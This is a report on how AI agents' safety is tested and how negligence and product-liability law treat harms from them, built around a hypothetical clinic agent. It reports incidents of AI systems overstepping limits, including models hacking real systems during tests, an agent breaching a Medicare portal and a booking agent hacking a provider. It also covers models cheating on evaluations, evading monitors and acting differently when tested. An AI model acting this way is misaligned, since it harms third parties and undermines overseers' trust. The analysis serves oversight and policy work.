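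| Records of earlier versions | Harm in ordinary use, over a great many tasks | Failures that nobody noticed, and the effect of later changes | Incident reports, usage counts and a list of changes |

### Whether benchmark scores predict harm

Benchmarks are cheap, and they let a reviewer compare many products on the same questions. The vendor's 2,000 patient emails would be a benchmark for the clinic's agent. But it is hard to work out from a score how much harm a product would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, criticises substitute measures such as how often a model refuses a request. Halving a toxicity score, for instance, doesn't necessarily halve the harm. An agent that refused to answer any email about symptoms would get a perfect refusal score, but it would turn away some patients who needed help.

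*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes earlier findings that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, and that the benchmarks disagree substantially with one another. A vendor could therefore improve its "safety" score by switching to a more capable model, or by choosing the benchmark on which its product scores best.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It found that some error-prone models had scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is weaker evidence, because almost any product would make some mistakes over that many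 conversations.

Part of the reason is that most benchmarks test responses to one question at a time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that fixed tests can't capture harm that develops over a long exchange. A patient might mention heartburn in one email and a sore arm in the next, and the agent would have to connect the two. A direct test of validity would compare many products' scores before sale with the harm they did afterwards. For office agents, this comparison would first require someone to start counting the harm.

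### Attacks by outside testers

In red teaming, outside testers try to make a product fail. They might spend a week sending the clinic's agent fake invoices, hiding commands in patients' emails and posing as the clinic's owner. Testers often report the share of their attacks that worked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this is the wrong figure, because a method that breaks every product can't distinguish good products from bad ones.

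In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails against a particular system, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to give equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would succeed against 85 percent of safe systems instead of 10 percent, its failure raises the odds by only 50 percent.

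Kaur made up these percentages to show how the method works, so a regulator would have to measure the real ones. The regulator could give the testers a mix of agents, some with planted faults and some that had done well in long use, and record which ones the testers made fail.

The result of a safety test also depends on the tester's budget. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A tester with little money might therefore fail to break a product that a well-funded criminal could.

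### Simulated work

In a simulation, testers can watch an agent do a long job without risking anyone's money. The developer could build a dummy inbox, calendar and bank account and let the agent use them to run an office for a simulated year.

Simulations can reveal behaviour that single questions wouldn't. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that an OpenAI model in simulated tests attacked software that other people would install, although nobody had authorised it to. The model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

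A good score needs checking as well. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A reviewer who sees only the final score can't tell whether an agent completed the task or cheated, so the vendor should provide the full logs.

### Tests that reached real systems

Tests that their designers believe are simulated sometimes reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. Each time, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal for such tests, the models were running without the public products' safeguards against hacking.

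In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

In July Anthropic largely accepted that explanation, but it took a harsher view in September, after its researchers had replayed parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real. In the replays, Mythos 5 generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

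For a regulator, the most important part of the assessment is that Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its audits before release. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both a real and a simulated network. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent.

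Those rates are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the network was fake. More generally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Anthropic thinks this kind of behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But the clinic's vendor can test only the situations it thinks of. If no test covered the bank's website going down on the day an invoice is due, nobody knows whether the agent would wait or look for another way to pay.

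### What a clean test proves

Suppose the vendor runs n independent tests and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1−p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent, because a clean result would be surprising at any higher rate:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−p) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1−p) is approximately −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. Kaur traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

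With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 tasks. If 10,000 clinics each gave the agent 100 tasks a day, it would do a million tasks daily, and the bound would be 300 serious failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the vendor would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one a day.

Only test cases that include a danger show how well the product handles it. Of the vendor's 2,000 test emails, 200 describe emergencies. Even if the agent catches all 200, it could still miss up to about 1.5 percent of emergencies in use (3/200, the upper 95 percent confidence limit). If 1,000 clinics each receive one emergency email a week, that could mean up to 15 missed emergencies a week.

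The same formula shows how often a review would catch a harmful product. The next table assumes that reviewers run 10,000 independent tests and reject the product if they see any serious failure.

| True rate of serious failures | Chance that the review catches it | Failures a day in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10 |
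| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 |

For a product that fails once in 100,000 tasks, the review therefore catches about 10 percent of cases instead of the assumed 80. With the other numbers in the cost model unchanged, approval is worthwhile only if a harmful product does about 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one does good in a month, up from 121 times.

Clean tests are still good evidence about common failures. Kaur considers a reviewer who is unsure whether a system's harm rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. Seeing 520 clean answers multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Kaur also audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough to test for frequent harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

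### Why tests are rarely independent

The 3/n rule requires tests that are independent of one another and typical of the work the agent will do. AI tests usually fall short on both.

The vendor might produce its 10,000 test emails by changing the names and dates in 200 templates. If the agent treats every version of a template alike, the vendor has effectively run only 200 tests, and the bound rises from 0.03 percent to 1.5 percent. Having a language model write the emails may not help much, because its emails tend to resemble each other.

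The work also changes in response to the agent. A fraudster who finds an invoice that the agent will wrongly pay can send it to every clinic that uses the agent. A trick that works on one clinic's human receptionist may fail at the next clinic, but the same software will respond in much the same way at all 10,000. A weakness that appeared once in 100,000 random tests could therefore cause thousands of wrong payments in a morning.

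### The same problem with self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving is needed to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

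That calculation assumes a perfect record. To show that the cars had a death rate 20 percent lower than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20 percent lower injury rate would take fewer miles, 161 million. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

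Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

Ten years later, we can compare their numbers with a large driving record. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. By the end of June, the city totals on its website added up to about 271 million. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. The figures are the company's own and depend on its benchmark for human drivers, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

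Deaths are still too rare to establish safety on their own. Even if those 271 million miles had included no deaths, they would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. Waymo also gathered its record largely by running a taxi service, which could not have started if a regulator had demanded that record before launch.

Makers of self-driving cars can compare their cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, but the clinic's vendor would first have to find out how often receptionists pay fake invoices.

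### Supervised trials and earlier versions

In a month-long supervised trial at ten clinics, with a nurse reading every reply, the chest-pain feature would handle about 40 emergency emails. If the agent missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3/40, or 7.5 percent, which is weaker than the result from the 200 test emails. The clinics would need 20 weeks to receive 200 emergency emails.

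The trial is still better evidence in other ways. Real patients write vaguely, attach photographs and reply to the wrong message, so the vendor would learn which situations its tests had left out. But the trial can't show whether the nurse will read the replies as carefully a year later.

An earlier version's record can be far larger. If last year's agent did 30 million tasks without a serious failure, the bound on the serious failure rate would be 1 in 10 million tasks. But the vendor can rely on that figure only if somebody would have noticed any serious failures and the new version behaves like the old one.

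The Anthropic incidents cast doubt on the first condition. The company's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR. When Anthropic tried one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 episode, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The share rose to about 50 percent when researchers removed the model's reasoning, including its statements about being in a simulation. The clinic's vendor would do better to look for failures in the clinics' bank statements than in the agent's own account of its work.

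The second condition can fail without anyone realising. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some of the exercises that teach a model to respect limits. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. A regulator with the same scores would probably have treated the two versions as equivalent.

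### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Evidence that a model can't do something dangerous may be out of date within a few months. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding three times in ten tries. A newer version later succeeded six times in ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

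AISI then built harder networks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it.

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into the network, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 put its true success rate above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence.

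AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't measure what a customer could do with the public product, or how the models would fare against an alert security team. It does show that the reassuring result for GPT-5.6 Sol was soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

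AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". Estimates of the pace of progress have also become outdated. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had since done better than projected.

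An approval that relies on a model's lack of skill should therefore expire quickly, and certainly when the vendor changes the model. If the clinic's agent stays under its payment limit only because it lacks the skill to get around it, the next model might have that skill. The evidence will stay valid longer if the bank enforces the limit on its own computers.

### A safety case for the clinic's agent

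A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so a reviewer can see which conclusion depends on which test. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do something dangerous, and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

The clinic's vendor might claim that version 4 of its agent, running a named model, is acceptably safe for paying invoices and answering emails about symptoms. The claim would cover only clinics that have a $200 daily limit on unconfirmed payments and a nurse who reads the replies. The evidence in this table is imaginary.

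| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices can't cost a clinic more than $200 a day | The bank enforces the limit, and outside testers couldn't get past it in two weeks | The clinic may raise the limit |
| The agent rarely tells a patient with an emergency to wait | It missed none of 200 test emails and none of 40 in a supervised trial | Both numbers are small |
| The nurse catches most of the agent's mistakes | Nurses caught nine in ten mistakes that the vendor had planted | Their attention may fade |
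| Clinics use the version that the vendor tested | The vendor fixes the version and reruns its tests every night | The model's developer may change it during the day |
| The vendor can stop a failure quickly | It switched off every agent within ten minutes in a drill | Somebody has to report the failure |

The developer can combine its claims about the agent and the nurse. Given the results on the 200 test emails, the agent could still miss up to 1.5 percent of emergencies. If the nurse overlooks a tenth of those mistakes, the combined rate is at most 0.15 percent. Across 1,000 clinics, that means at most 1.5 missed emergencies a week instead of 15.

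But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the nurse and the agent make their mistakes independently. A patient who writes "feeling a bit off since lunch" might mislead them both. In the worst case, the nurse misses every emergency that the agent misses, and the bound stays at 15 a week. To measure how often nurses catch the agent's mistakes, the vendor would need to test them on emergencies that the agent missed. The agent missed none in its tests, so the vendor would have to use ones that weaker models missed.

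A reviewer could reasonably accept this case for payments and refuse it for emergencies. The payment claim relies mainly on the bank's limit, which works however badly the agent behaves, whereas the emergency claim relies on 240 emails and a nurse's attention.

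## Foreseeable harm in law, and what a certificate would change in court

If the clinic's agent tells a patient who is having a heart attack to wait for an appointment, the family can usually sue the vendor, even if a reviewer accepted the agent's safety case. In the United States and other common-law countries, the most widely available claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claim generally succeeds only if the harm was foreseeable, and with AI agents the two sides will often disagree about what the harm was.

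### Foreseeability at three stages

A patient suing a vendor for negligence must first show that the vendor owed patients a duty of care. The vendor owed one if it could foresee that carelessness might hurt people like them. A judge usually decides this, so a vendor that wins on duty never faces a jury. Courts in some American states, including Arizona and Iowa, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty.

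Next comes breach, which is about whether the vendor took reasonable care. American judges often explain it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, a defendant who leaves the precaution out is careless when:

B < P × L

If a clinic receives 24 fake invoices a year and its agent pays one in 500, at $4,000 per mistake, the expected loss is 24/500 × $4,000, or $192 a year. A vendor that leaves out a check on account numbers is negligent if the check would prevent these losses for $50 a year, but not if it costs $500. Foreseeability matters because the vendor is responsible only for a risk whose probability a reasonable vendor would have known.

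The last stage is proximate cause, known in some countries as remoteness. It limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. A heart attack at home is clearly one of the risks of telling a patient to wait. If a bus hits the patient while they are walking to a pharmacy, the vendor probably isn't liable, even though the patient would not have been on that street without the agent's advice.

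*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of over 20 lawyers and academics, distinguishes between the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it happens. Whether the risk was foreseeable matters for duty, and whether the type of harm was foreseeable matters for remoteness. The manner generally doesn't have to be foreseeable, so a vendor can be liable even if nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events.

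Two British cases show that the outcome can depend on how the court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open and surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him. He won because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The worker lost because the judges thought a splash was foreseeable but an eruption wasn't. If they had described the harm as "burns from the vat", he might well have won.

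The patient's family could also describe the harm in general terms, saying that an agent that advises patients gave one of them dangerous advice. That is obviously foreseeable. The vendor would prefer a more detailed description, in which the patient mentioned a sore arm in a reply about a double booking and the agent filed the email as a complaint.

### Whether unpredictable machines defeat negligence law

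Curtis Karnow, who proposed the registry for software agents in 1996, doubted that tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, would work for them. He argued that when agents from many owners work together, nobody can pick out one cause of a failure, and that much of an agent's value comes from doing things nobody programmed. If the clinic's agent and a supplier's agent agree on a payment neither owner wanted, it is hard to show which owner should have expected it.

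Others think existing law needs much less repair. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and calls for targeted refinements. Courts already hear medical cases with uncertain causes, such as when nobody knows whether the right treatment would have helped. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reports that Herbosch would allow liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil's similar view of proximate cause would make developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk.

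This approach handles the heart attack easily, but "type of harm" can become so broad that it no longer limits anything. The Singapore group discussed a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its owner might not foresee theft but would foresee financial losses, at least from bad trades. Yet a bad trade hurts the owner or its customers, while theft hurts strangers. If "financial loss" covers both, nearly every expensive mistake an agent makes is foreseeable.

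Abungu adds a reason why developers should bear the risk. On this view, unpredictability results from "abstraction choices": developers choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict, so they shouldn't be able to use the result as a defence. Abungu proposes a three-part rule for cases where an autonomous agent causes personal injury:

1. Courts keep existing foreseeability law where it already favours injured people.
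2. At the duty stage, they replace detailed factual inquiries with broad categories, treating it as foreseeable that agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.
3. At the breach and proximate cause stages, they keep looking closely at the facts, so that liability doesn't become unlimited.

The argument from choice is only partly convincing. Nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable agent whose every step people can predict, so developers can often avoid opacity only by not selling the agent. But they do choose whether an agent can open a web browser or send money without confirmation. Some members of the Singapore group similarly said that whoever grants an agent more autonomy may also be accepting the risk of unintended behaviour.

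Another way to choose the level of description, based on the breach formula, is to match it to the precaution. Suppose there are 1,000 strange ways for an agent to break into another company's computer, each with a chance of one in a million a year. None is worth guarding against on its own. But if a single restriction on internet access would block them all, the relevant probability is about one in 1,000 a year. The developer can see that the restriction may be worth imposing without foreseeing any particular route.

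### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

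OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia on September 10. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its own response.

Suppose Services Australia sued for negligence. The breach looks hard to foresee if it is described in detail, with the failed attempt on one agency and the switch to another, but much easier to foresee if it is described as "a capable agent with internet access gets into a system it has no right to enter". A claimant's lawyer would show the court the Singapore paper, which is dated May 2026, a month before the breach, and whose main example is an agent that hacks into a server to finish an ordinary errand.

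The case on breach looks stronger still. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales suggested a simple precaution, disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have stopped this attack, but an agent learning to do online research needs some access to websites. A copy of public websites, or a list of permitted ones, might have been enough. The company would also need to explain why it ran the agent without its usual safeguards.

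The type of loss might be a bigger obstacle to such a claim than foreseeability. The agency's losses seem to be mostly staff time and repairs, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence. Abungu's rule wouldn't help, because it covers only personal injury.

An AI agent can't have intent or knowledge, the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age, so in a criminal case the prosecutor would have to prove the required state of mind in the person or company behind it. That is very difficult if the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. In November, Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported that the government was considering making it a crime for an AI company to fail to take reasonable precautions against harm by its models. Under such a law, prosecutors wouldn't need to find intent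 in a machine, but a court would still have to decide which harms the company should have tried to prevent.

Neither an approval before sale nor a product rating would necessarily have covered the agent, since OpenAI was still using it internally.

### The booking agent

In the Singapore example, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. Her card details are in a document on the servers of a cloud provider, Z, and she has told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. One night she tells it to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that it would normally consult her, but she is asleep and the class might fill up. It hacks into Z's servers, causing more downtime and exposing other customers' documents. Some of those customers then have their identities stolen.

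IMDA's working group generally agreed that damage to Z and the others was foreseeable in fact. But Y might have been too distant from them legally to owe them a duty of care, since a duty to everyone whose computers an agent could reach would be a duty to the whole world. On breach, the group listed measures each company could reasonably have taken. The model's developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and disclosed how often it fails to ask for confirmation. Y could have tested the agent's tendency to do illegal things. Alice could have watched the agent constantly, but that would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

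Remoteness was the most difficult stage. Some thought the hack was an abnormal escalation from a daily errand, while others replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things. The second view is too broad, because "something unexpected" isn't a type of harm. "Unauthorised access to a computer that stands between the agent and its task" would be narrow enough to count as one, and it fits both Z's servers and the Medicare portal.

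By August a case like this had been reported. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that an Australian had asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. A vendor that sells a booking agent after such reports will find it harder to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. Each publicised incident widens the range of foreseeable harms, so precautions that were adequate in May may no longer be enough by December.

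The group also considered that the hack could have happened even if every company in the example had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and the identity-theft victims would then bear their own losses. Strict liability would compensate them without proof of carelessness, for example by having one company pay first and recover shares from the others. Some members worried that companies would stay out of markets where liability had no limit. They discussed capping strict liability, restricting it to high-risk uses, and limiting how many steps from the agent a victim can be.

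### Foreseeable misuse and defective products in Europe

The EU's AI Act makes foreseeability part of product design. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and describe them in the instructions. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. For an AI agent, this would include misuse caused by a hidden command in a supplier's automated email as well as misuse caused by a careless receptionist.

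The definition leaves a gap, however. A vendor could easily predict that some clinic will use its office agent for recruitment, which is on the Act's high-risk list. But the vendor doesn't have to plan for that use, because the duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies to systems that are already high-risk, and an agent intended for bookings and invoices isn't.

The new Product Liability Directive will matter more to injured people. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, once countries have put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. A maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if the maker was careful. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

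An injured person still has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage, but the directive makes both easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

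A European patient whose heart attack the agent missed could use these rules. The clinic couldn't use them to recover the $4,000 it lost to a fake invoice, and Z couldn't use them to recover losses from its downtime, because the directive doesn't cover companies or purely financial loss. It covers people, for injury, damaged property and lost data. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based AI claims in 2025, so recovering the clinic's and Z's losses depends on contracts and national law.

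Foreseeability still matters in one of the maker's defences. A maker can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The test is what experts could have discovered, so not looking for defects doesn't help a vendor. If the vendor keeps updating its software, the relevant time runs until the product leaves its control. The vendor of a hosted booking agent therefore can't rely on what experts knew at launch if a well-known break-in happened a year later.

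### How approval affects lawsuits

In most American negligence cases, complying with a safety regulation is evidence of care, but a jury can still decide the company should have done more. Breaking a regulation is often enough to prove carelessness. An approval would normally help the clinic's vendor in court but not end the case, unless Congress gave it more weight.

In 1976, Congress barred states from setting requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court counts many damages claims under state law as requirements. Whether the law bars a claim depends heavily on how the FDA reviewed the device.

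Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after a faulty wire caused her pacemaker to fail. The device had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, so the agency had only found it substantially equivalent to older ones. The Supreme Court allowed her lawsuit, noting that the average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval.

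*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. His doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, in a type of artery the label warned against. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the device's full premarket approval barred the Riegels' claims about its design and label. The FDA had weighed the benefits and risks of that exact design, and a jury that demanded a safer one would have added its own requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker departed from what the FDA approved.

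Drugs have no equivalent clause for this kind of claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Court let her keep her award even though the FDA had approved the label. So even a thorough review doesn't automatically block lawsuits.

The FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin app with a language model, through the 510(k) route, so under *Lohr* an injured patient can probably sue. The difference between the two device cases seems sensible, since a maker gets strong protection only after a demanding review. But it leaves people like Riegel with no compensation from the maker, even if the FDA badly misjudged the design.

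*Riegel*-style protection for AI agents would also raise the question of which version the authority had approved. If the vendor installed a new model in March without permission, a patient hurt in April could argue that the approval no longer applied. Changes made under an approved change plan would probably remain protected. A vendor might therefore keep an old, less safe model to stay protected. A law could prevent this by ending the protection after, say, six months, or once the vendor learns of a serious fault and fails to fix it.

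### Certificates in exchange for protection

A law can also reward companies with protection from lawsuits if they get a certificate. This is called a safe harbour, and the main proposals differ in how much protection they offer.

| Proposal | What the company does | What it gets | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer (2016) | Gets its system certified by a public agency | Liability only for negligence; uncertified systems face strict liability | Sue, but has to prove carelessness |
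| Karnow (1996) | Registers its agent and pays a premium based on risk | The registry pays for the harm | Claim from the registry without proving fault |
| Ball (2025) | Meets the standards of a private body that the government has authorised | Protection from suits over customers' misuse of its models | Sue the customer, or sue the developer over other harms |

Dean Ball's version, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write the fake invoices, the clinic couldn't sue the developer. The protection wouldn't apply if the clinic's agent gave deadly advice on its own, because that wouldn't be customer misuse.

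The main objection is that a company with less to lose in court will take less care. Suppose 1,000 clinics together lose $192,000 a year to fake invoices, and a new check would prevent $144,000 of that for $60,000. A vendor that has to pay for the losses will install the check because doing so saves it $84,000. A vendor with complete immunity saves nothing by installing it, so it will do so only if customers demand it or the certificate requires it, and a certification standard written last year may not mention it.

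Scherer's scheme keeps more of the incentive. A vendor that leaves out a $60,000 check that would prevent $144,000 of losses is negligent under the breach formula, so it would still be liable if the clinics could prove negligence. The incentive disappears only for precautions whose absence a court wouldn't notice, such as a month of extra research. Karnow's registry keeps an incentive if the premium falls when the vendor installs the check, but the registry would need enough loss data to set the discount.

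Ball's exemption is harder to judge. It could weaken a developer's reasons to prevent misuse with safeguards like Fable's. But lawsuits may be an especially weak deterrent for misuse, since the largest harms could exceed anything the company can pay. For those harms, the tests required by a good certificate might protect people better than the threat of a lawsuit. It is hard to see why the exemption should also cover ordinary losses that the company can pay.

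Some evidence suggests that less liability for makers can make users more careful. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This supports leaving some risk with the clinic, which sets the payment limit. But the aircraft had already been built when the exemption began to apply to them, so the finding is weak evidence of how carefully makers would design new products. A patient who gets a bad reply also lacks the control that a pilot has.

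Texas already has a narrower safe harbour. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence against state enforcement if they substantially follow a federal risk framework for generative AI or discover a violation through their own testing. The defence isn't a general protection against lawsuits by injured people, so it gives companies a reason to test without taking away victims' claims.

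### How published hazards become evidence

A foreseeability rating would probably come with a list of known hazards. If the list for the clinic's agent includes "may tell patients with vague symptoms to wait" and the agent then does so, the family no longer has to argue about what a reasonable vendor would have anticipated, because the vendor had notice. If the vendor knew of the hazard and did little about it, a jury might add punitive damages.

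A clinic that read the list's warning and then stopped having a nurse check the replies would also find it hard to deny that it knew the risk. The vendor could therefore use the list to pass responsibility to the clinic. IMDA's working group worried that disclaimers could have a similar effect, leaving the user with all the risk if every company can escape liability by stating that agents behave unexpectedly. The patient would be even worse off, having probably never seen the list.

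One likely response is for vendors to list too few hazards. Suppose a family that wins a typical lawsuit over a missed emergency receives $1 million, and that families win 40 percent of the time if the hazard wasn't listed and 70 percent if it was. Listing the hazard then costs the vendor an average of $300,000 more per lawsuit. If the company's documents reveal half of all concealed hazards, the extra penalty for concealment has to exceed $600,000 before listing the hazard is cheaper. A vendor could also avoid the penalty by not running the test that would find the hazard.

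The opposite response is to list everything. In 2011 Jon Duke and colleagues examined more than 5,600 American drug labels and found an average of about 70 side effects on each, with as many as 525 on one. A vendor could likewise publish 500 hazards, from "may misread a date" to "may attack computer systems". Every accident would then be on the list, but the list would not help the clinic decide which emails a person should check. It would still get a perfect score if the rating simply counted the share of accidents that the vendor had listed.

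Lawmakers could keep the list out of court, as US law does with the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which nobody can use as evidence in a damages suit. Companies would be more candid, but injured people would lose valuable evidence. A milder rule would bar the list as proof of fault but let claimants use the underlying test results and incident reports.

Another option is to make the vendor attach a probability to each hazard, so that a rater can penalize false alarms as well as surprises. The 500-item list would then score badly unless most items had honest, very low estimates. Courts could also treat any hazard that a standard set of tests would have revealed as foreseeable, whether or not the vendor ran the tests, so that vendors would not benefit from skipping them.

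The best system would probably combine probability estimates, compulsory tests and a limited safe harbour. If the vendor listed a hazard, estimated its probability honestly and took the precautions that the estimate justified, a court would presume that the vendor had been careful, though the family could try to prove otherwise. A vendor that knew of a hazard and left it out would lose the presumption and pay a penalty. This system depends on telling honest estimates from convenient ones, which requires a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes.

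### How insurers treat AI agents

Insurers have been limiting what their ordinary policies cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

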